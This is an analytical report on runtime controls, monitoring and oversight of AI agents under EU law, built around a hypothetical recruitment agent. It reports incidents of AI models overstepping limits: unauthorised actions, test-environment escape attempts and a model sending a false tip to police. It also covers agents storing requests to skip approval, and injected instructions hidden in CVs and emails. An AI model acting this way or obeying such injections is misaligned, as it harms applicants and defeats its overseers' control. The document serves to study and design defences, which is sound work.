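One explanation for the lag is that there is no agreed way to measure what an agent does. A participant in the NIST workshops said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." To detect a decline, a provider needs a baseline, a limit on how far performance may move from it, and a set of cases with known correct answers. Rao and colleagues report difficulties with all three. Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and results vary between runs.

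Measures also differ between uses. A hospital might count missed diagnoses and an employer might compare shortlisting rates, so a monitoring software company cannot easily build one product for both. Privacy also makes monitoring harder. To find out whether the recruitment agent disadvantages people with career breaks, its provider would need details from applicants' CVs at 200 employers, and some employers would have good reason to refuse to share them.

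This explains the lack of drift detection quite well. But it does not explain why four of the agents in the Index have no documented way to stop them, because a stop button needs no baseline. Anthropic also did not need a new way of measuring behaviour to discover the false tip, because the submission was a single event in the logs and the company only had to look for it.

### Standards that arrive after the products

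Workshop participants also complained that they had no standards to check their monitoring against. In Europe, standards have developed more slowly than agents. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and made a similar request for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025.

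| Law | Deadline in the Commission's request | Later target | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 30 April 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III |
| Cyber Resilience Act | In stages, from 30 August 2026 to 30 October 2027 | None | 11 December 2027 |

If CEN and CENELEC meet their target for the AI Act, the recruitment agent's provider will have about eleven months to apply the finished standards. It may have less, because the Commission must first cite them in the Official Journal. The last group of Cyber Resilience Act standards is due only six weeks before that Act's duties start.

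Other aids to compliance are also unfinished. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Certain deployers must carry out this assessment before using a high-risk system and update it if relevant elements change during use. The finished template could help them decide which changes in an agent are relevant.

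Some evidence suggests that companies would adopt a standard for runtime controls if they had one. Staufer and colleagues found signs of general security and compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents, so most companies do follow standards that customers ask for. It is less certain that adoption would make the agents easier to control. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, have several compliance certifications and underwent an outside security test, but HubSpot publishes neither the test's method nor its results, and it leaves agent-specific safeguards largely to its customers.

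Late standards are also a weak excuse for leaving out simple controls. Anthropic built one such control after its earlier incidents, without waiting for a European standard. It is a *classifier*, a program that sorts actions into categories, designed to recognise attempts to escape from a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

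### Several companies, each with some of the controls

With most agents, no single company can see and control everything. Staufer and colleagues compare OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with HubSpot's Breeze. OpenAI develops the model and the surrounding program, and can see how people use the agent. HubSpot uses OpenAI's models, and its customers design and configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Neither OpenAI nor HubSpot has much control over outside tools.

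The recruitment agent has the same problem. Suppose that on a Friday evening it starts inviting the wrong applicants to interviews. The company that hosts the model could cut off the provider's account, but that would stop the agent for all 200 employers. The calendar's owner could block the agent's access, but cannot tell which invitations are wrong. The employer's recruiters could recognise the mistake, but they have gone home. The provider is best placed to build a control that stops only the invitations, but it would need the employer to explain how to recognise a wrong one.

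The law and contracts can prevent the companies from sharing more information. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and that confidentiality promises to business customers may also block sharing. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, so the employer may not know there is anything to monitor.

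If divided control is an important cause of the lag, companies that control more of the agent should document more of its safety. The Index partly supports this. Safety information was missing for 66% of entries on business platforms, where customers do much of the configuration, and for 44% of entries on chat-based agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but Moonshot AI, which also develops its own models, had information in only one. The large American developers have more money and face more public attention than most of the others, which could explain much of the difference.

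The false tip is further evidence that divided control is not the whole explanation. Anthropic had trained the model, written the instructions, run the test and stored the logs. The police owned only the website, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests they could have recognised the sender as an AI model.

### Cost and competition

Monitoring costs money, and customers do not always want to pay for it. One participant in the NIST workshops said there was no incentive to build monitoring as an extra feature without customers' support. Others mentioned the expense of following long agent tasks and having a person check the work, as well as a shortage of qualified staff. Rao and colleagues cite research that predicts a "monitorability tax", where a developer accepts a slower, more expensive or slightly less capable agent because it is easier to monitor.

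None of these statements includes an amount, so it is hard to tell whether monitoring is too expensive or just an easy item to cut. The recruitment agent's provider could log every change to the agent's memory quite cheaply. Paying a specialist to read those changes every day for 200 employers would cost far more, and a competitor that skipped this review could charge less.

Competition affects the largest developers too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. They may be sincere, but a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to competitors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping, though they had slowed or paused some training and releases.

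Companies also have little to gain from reporting their own failures. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that much of the relevant information is confidential and that disclosing it can harm the company. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act on an incident in May. A supervisor who hears only about the incidents companies choose to report cannot easily tell which controls are missing.

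Anthropic's decision to cut off web access suggests that a control's drawbacks mainly affect *when* a company introduces it. The company accepted the loss of useful tests once it had an embarrassing incident to explain. Before then, losing those tests would have seemed to bring no obvious benefit.

### More activity than people can review

Human oversight is much harder when an agent works faster than people can read. Some agents also leave no natural moment for anyone to step in. Staufer and colleagues found five agents that users cannot easily interrupt or redirect during a task, and six business agents that can start work without human involvement after an event such as a new email.

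People can review the logs afterwards, but there may be far too many to read. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent, because of the volume, to search about 141,000 *transcripts*, the records of what a model did during a task. The search found three cases of unauthorised access. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. One of these contained a fourth case, from January.

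Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 770,000 hours, a year's work for more than 400 people.

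The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the worst incidents, but an AI reviewer can miss things too, and people can check only a small sample of its decisions. The first search went wrong before the review step, by leaving out some of the transcripts that needed checking. More reviewers would not have helped, because they would never have seen those transcripts.

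Of the five explanations, this one fits the false tip best. Anthropic had the record of the submission for 72 days, but it was one of a great many, and apparently nothing had marked it as urgent. An employer would have the same difficulty if it kept complete logs of the recruitment agent but read them only after a complaint.

### The case that the tools already exist

Some people would argue that runtime controls don't lag at all, because companies can already buy or build most of what they need and the difficulty is getting them to use it. Engineers have monitored ordinary software automatically for many years, and Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in commercial and open-source tools for monitoring AI. Two-thirds of the agents in the Index have a documented way to pause or stop them.

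One could defend the law's silence about methods. A rule that made every agent get approval before each action would be sensible for payments but absurd for calendar searches, and it might be out of date within a year. NIST's risk framework leaves the method open for similar reasons, and the AI Act's human oversight duty is also flexible.

This argument is convincing for simple controls. A provider can log memory changes, restrict access to a database or hold outgoing messages with long-established technology. The argument is much less convincing for gradual changes in behaviour, where the provider first has to decide what to measure. Rao and colleagues note that older monitoring tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. One workshop participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial products, which a small employer could hardly do itself.

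Lawmakers can also specify the result and let providers choose the method. For instance, they could require a provider to show how quickly it would notice a prohibited action. The provider would still have an incentive to choose a cheap and weak method, so the regulator would need staff with the skill and time to test it.

### What supervisors can check

The Commission's AI Office gained new powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That may be enough, since the unit can choose a few models to examine closely, but 36 people could not repeat a search like Anthropic's without relying heavily on AI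 tools or on the company's own results.

The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers are sufficient but wants the AI Office to have more resources, expertise and political support. Soares also cites Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who points out that the Act regulates products and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Such a model can affect real systems before it reaches the market.

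So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its first formal requests for information covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

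The answers will come from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims. The false tip supports their argument, because if the Commission had asked Anthropic in August whether any of its models had contacted the police, the company could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such case.

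The national authority that supervises the recruitment agent's provider also has to cover many other kinds of AI system. An inspector there could ask the provider for its logs and monitoring plan. To find out whether the controls work, the inspector would also have to see the agent attempt something it should not do, preferably in a test on a copy with the same memories and permissions as the one the employer uses.

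## Controls that act while the agent runs

Suppose the recruitment agent has ranked an applicant 41st for an accounts job and proposes to send a rejection email. A *control layer*, ordinary software between the model and its tools, receives the model's request to use the email tool and can pass it on, hold it or refuse it.

Nannini and colleagues list drafting rejection emails as a typical action of recruitment agents. They also link such agents to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, the article gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The GDPR already applies, so an employer has a reason to install a control layer well before December 2027.

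| Step | What happens to the rejection email | Duty it helps to meet | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | The layer checks a credential issued to this agent | Cybersecurity and logging (AI Act, Arts. 15 and 12) | That the agent still behaves as it did at approval |
| Check permission | The layer looks up whether the agent may send emails | Cybersecurity (Art. 15) | That this email is appropriate |
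| Evaluate policy | The layer applies rules on recipients, content and earlier steps | Risk management (Art. 9) | That the rules cover every harm |
| Ask a person | A recruiter approves, changes or stops the email | Human oversight (Arts. 14 and 26; GDPR, Art. 22) | That the recruiter really considered the application |
| Execute | The layer passes the approved text to the mail server | Human oversight (Art. 14) | That rejecting the applicant was right |
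| Record | The layer logs the request, the decision and the result | Logging and monitoring (Arts. 12 and 72) | Why the model ranked the applicant 41st |
| Stop or undo | Someone halts the agent or reopens the application | Human oversight and corrective action (Arts. 14 and 20) | That the applicant has lost nothing |

### Rules on a single action

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control layer that their company, Aurite AI, runs in private pilots. The agent receives a credential based on facts about the running program, such as where it runs, and the credential expires within minutes. The layer uses the identity proven by the connection and ignores any name the agent writes into its request. If the agent instead sent a rejection using a recruiter's password, every log would show that the recruiter had sent it.

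Permission to use the email tool does not determine which emails the agent may send, so a rule on a single action has to check the details of the request. For the rejection email, the rule could confirm that the address matches the one in the applicant's file and that the vacancy is still open.

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try, so Oswal and Cadeddu's layer refuses any action that no rule permits and shows it to an administrator. If the owner of the interview calendar adds a function that emails everyone invited, the agent's first attempt to use it fails, and the employer learns that the function exists. The layer keeps one entry for each kind of unknown action, because an agent may retry a refused action often enough to fill the log.

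Oswal and Cadeddu also describe the drawbacks but don't measure them. Every action has to wait for the check, every agent needs a helper program for its credentials, and a fault in the layer stops the agents that depend on it.

### Rules on a whole sequence

Some harmful sequences consist entirely of permitted actions. The recruitment agent is allowed to read confidential references from former employers, because it needs them to rank applicants, and it is also allowed to email applicants. But if it reads a reference and then writes to the applicant, "your former manager had concerns about your attendance", it has disclosed confidential information. A rule that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow both steps.

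Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. Each rule *j* is a function

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*<sub>i</sub>, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P*<sub>i</sub> the steps it has taken so far, *s*\* the action it proposes and Σ a record that all the organisation's agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt is not a rule in this sense, because it cannot stop an action.

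The shared record covers cases that involve several agents. Suppose another agent handles sick leave and passes a summary about an internal applicant to the recruitment agent. Both agents may have stayed within their permissions, but the shared record can show that health information has reached a hiring decision.

The control layer combines the rules into one score:

*v*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

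One of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules applies when an agent sends data outside the organisation. It divides the sensitivity score of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum possible score. If the reference scores 8 out of 10, the rule returns 0.8 for the rejection email. Another rule's score rises the longer a task goes on, and might be 0.1 here. The combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. Depending on thresholds the employer sets, the layer then lets the email through, pauses the task to ask a person or give the agent a hint, or blocks the email and ends the task.

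The first rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email says. A polite two-line rejection would also score 0.8 if the agent had opened the reference beforehand, so the employer might have to review nearly every email. Another weakness is that the formula for the combined score gives the true probability only if the rules fail independently. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, even if the same minor concern triggers all ten. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules without enforcement at first, to see what they would have stopped.

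Kaptein and Khan present no experiments, and they are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. Nobody has yet compared the system's scores with actual violations, so the scores currently express how serious a concern is. A score of 0.1 would not mean that one email in ten breaks a rule. A log of these scores could still support an employer's case that it manages risks during operation. The checks also depend on every action passing through the layer, which an agent that can write and run its own code might bypass.

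### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Many workplace rules concern what has to happen after an action. Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype called AgenticRei that handles such duties alongside permissions and prohibitions. An employer could write its policy on rejections like this:

- *Prohibition:* the agent may not send rejections.
- *Permission:* the agent may send a rejection that a named recruiter has approved, and this rule takes priority over the prohibition.
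- *Obligation:* after sending a rejection, the agent must file the reasons within a day.
- *Dispensation:* the agent need not file reasons if the applicant had already withdrawn.

The policy states which rule takes priority, so the result does not depend on the order in which the rules are written. Rules can also cover classes of data. For example, a ban on reading health records applies to a new type of medical certificate as soon as someone classifies it as a health record.

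In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision. The prototype only simulates the check that an approval comes from the right person, so the measured time does not include a real signature check.

This design suits legal duties that accompany an action. For example, the employer could let the agent rank an application on condition that it sends the applicant the notice required by Article 26. The layer creates this obligation automatically but cannot make the agent fulfil it. It tracks the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. A filed reason may also be untrue.

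Joshi and colleagues also use the design to counter the gradual loosening of limits they describe. If the loan agent's approval limit is part of the policy, a manager who wants to raise it has to change the policy, and the bank can audit that change and require someone else's consent.

### Behavioural contracts

A *behavioural contract* describes what an agent must not do and what counts as acceptable work. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a contract that sets out the preconditions, the requests it covers, the acceptable outcomes, a way to judge the agent's work, and the limits on that work. The acceptable outcomes can include declining to decide or passing the case to a person. A contract for the recruitment agent might accept either a justified rejection or a question to the recruiter about an unclear CV. If the provider counted only completed rejections as successes, it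 would favour versions of the agent that guess.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns contracts into programs that check each tool call. A contract contains an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. The assumption might be that the database returns the right applicant's file. If the database returns the wrong file, the checker reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. This distinction could help the provider and the employer establish who caused an incident.

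They write guarantees in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. Two guarantees for the rejection email might be:

G(*reject* → *approved*)

G(*reject* → F *reasons*)

G means "at every step" and F means "now or at a later step". Under the first guarantee, a recruiter must approve a rejection before the agent sends it, so the checker can block any rejection email that lacks approval. Under the second, the agent must file reasons at some point after a rejection. The checker cannot record a violation while the session continues, because the agent might still file them. When the session ends, the checker reminds the agent to file any missing reasons and records a failure if it does not.

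Xiao and colleagues tested their system, ContrAgent, on simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and libraries. A written procedure allowed some tasks and forbade others. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None (the task took 1.96 s) |
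| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked nearly everything it should have, but also most of the legitimate work. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked less well as procedures grew longer, and with ten or more conditions the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a smaller Gemini model, the prompt method's safety score fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

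These are strong results for a check that uses few resources, but the test suits the method well because every task came with an explicit procedure. An employer's idea of a fair rejection is much harder to write down. Xiao and Liu also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries or search results. The checker reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call that the checker could block. This is a serious gap for recruitment, where an applicant could hide "rank this candidate first" in a CV. The agent could follow that instruction without making a forbidden tool call, because it is supposed to rank candidates.

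Other contracts allow for small mistakes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate *hard* limits, which an agent must never break, from *soft* limits, which it may briefly miss. An agent satisfies its contract if two conditions hold, each with probability at least *p*:

- it breaks no hard limit during a session;
- whenever the share of soft limits it meets falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within *k* steps.

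Suppose the recruitment agent has ten soft limits, such as those on tone and length, with δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3. It may break one of them indefinitely, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to recover. Sending a rejection without approval would break a hard limit, and no later correction would make up for it.

An earlier version of this work included tests with seven models and 1,980 sessions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This improvement in detection does not show that the agents made better decisions.

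Bhardwaj and colleagues also define a drift score:

*D* = 0.6 × (1 − *compliance*) + 0.4 × *JSD*

Here *compliance* is the weighted share of conditions the agent meets, and *JSD* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much its recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a reference session. Both range from 0 to 1. A provider could use the score for post-market monitoring, but it would miss some important changes. For example, if the agent still rejects 70% of applicants but now rejects more people with career breaks, its mix of actions is the same, so the score would not change unless the contract had a condition on career breaks.

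### When a person has to decide

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a *rule of two* in its guidance on agents. Under this rule, an agent should never combine all three risk factors without human oversight. The law firm Freshfields summarises the factors as processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and acting autonomously. The rule comes from browser security, and the AEPD presents it as a minimum.

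The recruitment agent combines all three because it reads CVs written by applicants, uses a candidate database that contains personal details, and sends emails. The employer can hardly keep personal data away from an agent that reads CVs and cannot vouch for what applicants write, so the practical solution is to put a person in charge of the agent's actions.

Approving emails may not be enough, however, because the AEPD also counts changes to an agent's long-term memory as actions. If the agent can write notes about a CV into its memory without review, it still combines the three factors. The rule is mainly about security, so an agent can comply with it and still discriminate. The AEPD says organisations must separately check that the information an agent uses is free of bias where it may affect a decision about a person.

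A person can step in before, during or after an action. The AEPD recommends approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. An employer could also hold rejection emails in an outbox for four hours, where a recruiter can remove any of them. *SARC* (2026), another framework for controlling agents, includes a queue that accounts for how long each action can still be reversed. In the outbox, the emails due to be sent soonest would come first. Reviewing a sample of sent emails takes less time and can reveal patterns, but the first applicants will already have read their rejections.

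While the agent waits, the layer could hold only the steps that depend on the decision, such as closing the application or offering the interview slot to someone else, and let the agent continue with other vacancies. The provider would have to record which steps depend on which. This is difficult for an agent with a memory, because a note about the unconfirmed rejection could influence the next ranking.

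Too many requests can make approval meaningless. If an employer rejects 300 applicants a week and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 25 hours. At 20 seconds each they take 100 minutes, but the recruiter can hardly do more than read the agent's summary. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces a wall of text under time pressure may become a "rubber stamp". They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and the AEPD also treats automation bias as a risk. Kaptein and colleagues also write that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. But it seems to fail the letter too, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

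Under the AEPD's criteria, reviewers need the authority to change the result, suitable training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information and enough time for each decision. The AEPD also recommends regular audits of whether the supervision works. Auditors can learn little from a high approval rate alone, because a recruiter who approves 299 of 300 rejections may be careless or may have a very good agent. Planted errors, like the faulty rankings suggested earlier, would help auditors tell which is true.

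Using a second AI model as the reviewer would save time, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, both would fail on 1% if their failures were independent, but on about 9.5% at the measured overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. A handoff is not quite a review, but an employer should at least avoid having a model check its own work.

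The scope of an approval also matters. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules blocks a high-risk agent's external actions until a human approval appears among the agent's earlier steps. Read literally, the rule would let a recruiter's approval of the first rejection in a batch cover the other 299. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a stricter model from software and hardware engineering, in which an approval covers one exact version, expires after a set time, and counts only if a second check immediately before execution confirms that it is still valid. Under this model, the recruiter's approval would lapse if the agent reworded the email or the applicant sent a missing certificate before the email went out.

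The approval rule also has to be outside the agent's memory. A control layer would then still hold the email even if the agent had stored a request to stop asking, as the agents that Liang and colleagues tested did.

### What the log should contain

Article 12 lets the provider decide most of what the log contains. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum that promotes an open-source tool, argues that every consequential action needs its own recorded decision and reason. A reply objects that the employer must also justify why it gave the agent those permissions. Both records are useful, since a log of 300 permitted emails does not show why the agent was allowed to send emails at all.

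The designs above suggest the following record for the rejection email:

- the agent's identity, the time and the running configuration;
- the proposed email and the earlier steps it depended on;
- each rule that applied, its version and its result;
- the person who approved the email, what they saw and what they decided;
- what the mail server did, and any later correction.

The version of each rule matters because an investigator may ask two years later why the layer let the email through, and by then the employer may have rewritten the rule. AgenticRei therefore records a hash of the whole policy with each decision. It logs the names of the data fields but not their contents, which protects applicants but means nobody can fully reconstruct a decision from the log alone.

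Kaptein and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the employer always keeps the decisions and rule versions, and stores the contents separately with stricter limits on access. For the recruitment agent, the second store would hold the CV and the email text. The employer would still need to set a deletion date for that store, late enough to allow for complaints.

An employer could also alter its own log after a complaint. Oswal and Cadeddu's system signs each entry and links it to earlier ones with hashes, so someone who holds an older copy can detect a rewrite. Even a complete and authentic log has limits because, as Koch points out, a trace can show what happened without proving that the result was acceptable.

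### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Waiting for a credential to expire is too slow in an emergency, because a looping agent could send hundreds of emails in those few minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu's layer therefore checks a stop switch before every action, so the agent's next email fails once someone uses the switch. The AEPD also recommends *circuit breakers*, which stop an agent automatically when it shows a predefined anomaly. The recruitment agent's breaker might trip after 50 rejections in a minute, but it would not react to a slow change in who gets rejected.

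The provider must also decide what happens when the control layer fails. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all actions the only acceptable default where the law requires guarantees. Blocking does little harm when it briefly delays a rejection email, but the same delay to an invitation for an interview the next morning could lose an applicant the job.

If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant by email, the employer can only repair the effects. It can apologise and reopen the application, provided the agent has not deleted the file and the job is still vacant. Someone also has to remove whatever the agent wrote in its memory about the rejection, or the agent may rank the applicant low again next time.

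### When every check passes

Suppose the applicant ranked 41st took three years off to raise children, and the recruiters' stored corrections have lowered her score. The agent has a valid credential and is allowed to send emails. The email is correctly addressed and reveals nothing confidential. The recruiter sees a reasonable explanation and approves it. The applicant has suffered discrimination even though every control worked as designed.

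The same limit appears in measurements. Xiao and colleagues ran their checker on 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones. It missed the rest because identifying them required interpreting the agent's words and actions, which a check of tool calls cannot do. Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may drift while each of its actions stays below the threshold for intervention.

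A control layer could at least count rejections across cases. It might hold further emails if the shortlisting rates of equally qualified applicants with and without career breaks differ by more than five percentage points. Someone would first have to define a career break and decide which applicants are equally qualified. At a small employer with a dozen such applicants with career breaks a year, one decision would change their shortlisting rate by about eight points, so chance alone could trigger the limit or hide a real problem.

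## Identifying the running agent and deciding when to reassess it

When a control layer shows that shortlisting rates have diverged, the provider needs to know which configuration produced the result and whether the difference is large enough to reopen the assessment. This requires a record of what was running and a way to tell a real shift from chance.

### Recording what is running

A *manifest* is a written list of the parts of an agent's running configuration. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes one called an agent bill of materials, after the component lists that software companies already keep. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes a similar document that also covers credentials, approvals and the data an agent can reach. A manifest for the recruitment agent could combine the two:

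| Part | Entry in the manifest | What the entry can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The host's certificate tying the model's name to a dated version | A change the host does not declare |
| Instructions | Hash of the text | Nothing, if the hash covers all of it |
| Tools | Hash of each tool's code, or of its description if the code is secret | New behaviour behind an unchanged description |
| Memory | Hash of the memory at the start | Every later correction |
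| Permissions | List of access rights and limits | A tool that can do more under the same permission |

Software puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the order of its entries doesn't matter, then calculates a hash. In *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for agents, each test result carries the hash of the manifest it belongs to. An inspector who had the recruitment agent's current hash could look up the tests run on exactly that configuration. If the current hash differed from the one on a test result, the inspector could compare the two manifests line by line and find, for example, that the calendar tool had changed.

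### Tying credentials to the configuration

A manifest from March does not prove what is running in September. *Attestation* is signed evidence of the current configuration, which an agent has to present before it gets access to something. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, includes a service for this. For the recruitment agent, the check could work as follows:

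1. The candidate database sends a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. A component outside the agent measures the configuration.
3. The component signs the result together with the nonce and the time.
4. The database compares the result with the approved values and grants access only if they match.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, builds the comparison into the agent's credential. The agent's certificate contains a hash of its tools and their permissions, and any change to them invalidates the certificate until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds, which is fast enough to run before every tool call. In tests with real language models, the system detected all seven attacks that Zhou had prepared and raised no false alarms. But for tools whose code is not public, the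 hash covers only the public description, so the check would miss the kind of drift that *ProbeID* found behind unchanged version numbers.

The timing of the check matters too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with approved values just before the agent's model runs, and refuses the request if anything differs. Its simulation makes this check only once, when a request enters the system. A recruitment agent that works through 300 applications in one task could therefore change halfway through without being checked again. The simulation also has no signatures, because the same process measures and checks the agent, but an employer that relies on its provider's measurements would need signatures.

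A hosted model is the hardest part to attest. If the host will not certify it, an outsider can send it a fixed set of questions and store the pattern of answers as a *fingerprint*. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that does this continuously. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) recommends publishing some of the questions so others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret so the host cannot prepare for them. A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a signature because a match shows only that the model still answers those questions the same way. Zhou's replay test, in which a verifier runs recorded requests again, has the same limit. After 100 matching replays, a substitute model could still differ on up to about 3% of such requests, at 95% confidence.

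### Why a hash is not enough

If the hash covers the memory, each of the recruitment agent's 300 or so daily memory entries cancels the agent's credentials until someone authorises it again. Leaving the memory out avoids this, but the hash then doesn't reflect the recruiters' corrections about career breaks.

Zhou deliberately leaves the memory out, arguing that tools determine what an agent *can* do and memory only influences what it *chooses* to do. This is reasonable for access control, because a stored note cannot give the agent a new tool, but it does not help with discrimination, where the harm comes from how the agent chooses between applicants.

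An agent that hasn't changed can also go wrong when a tool it uses changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with stored experience stop checking whether a tool still works the same way. They repeated the old usage 69% of the time when the tool's definition showed the change, and 99% of the time when only the documentation did.

Qin and colleagues avoid the problem of the changing hash by hashing a signed statement of what each robot is for, what authority it has and who may update it. The robot keeps its identity however much it learns, as long as nobody changes the statement. This makes it clear who is accountable for the robot, but a recruitment agent that had learned to discriminate would also keep its identity. Behaviour cannot replace the hash as an identifier either, because Qin and colleagues' tests of how well models follow operators' rules did not distinguish between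 two leading models.

A more useful definition combines the two. The running agent counts as the assessed one if the hash of its controlled parts is unchanged and its behaviour has stayed within stated tolerances:

*H*(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *I*<sub>t</sub>, *T*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>) = *H*(*M*<sub>0</sub>, *I*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub>, *P*<sub>0</sub>) and |*b*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) − *b*<sub>j</sub>(0)| ≤ *δ*<sub>j</sub> for every measure *j*

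*H* is the hash of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, *b*<sub>j</sub> is a measured behaviour such as a shortlisting rate, and *δ*<sub>j</sub> is the most that measure may change. The memory can change as long as each *b*<sub>j</sub> changes by no more than *δ*<sub>j</sub>.

The provider has to show that the behaviour is within the tolerance. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test will fail to find one between almost any two agents. *Equivalence testing* presumes that the difference is larger than the tolerance until the data show otherwise. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) used it to compare models before and after further training, and counted a result as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of more than five percentage points in either direction.

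Suppose the recruitment agent shortlisted 30% of 200 applications at approval and 30% of another 200 in September. The uncertainty is about 7.5 points either way, so the agent fails the equivalence test even though the results are identical. With 1,000 applications each time, the uncertainty falls to about 3.4 points, and the agent passes if the results are within about 1.6 points of each other. Giving both versions the same applications would usually reduce the number needed.

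The choice of measures matters at least as much as the sample size. If one applicant in ten has had a career break, the agent could reject every applicant with a career break and its overall shortlisting rate would fall by only three points, from 30% to 27%. A five-point tolerance on the overall rate would allow this, so the provider needs a separate tolerance for each group it wants to protect.

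### Authority that depends on current evidence

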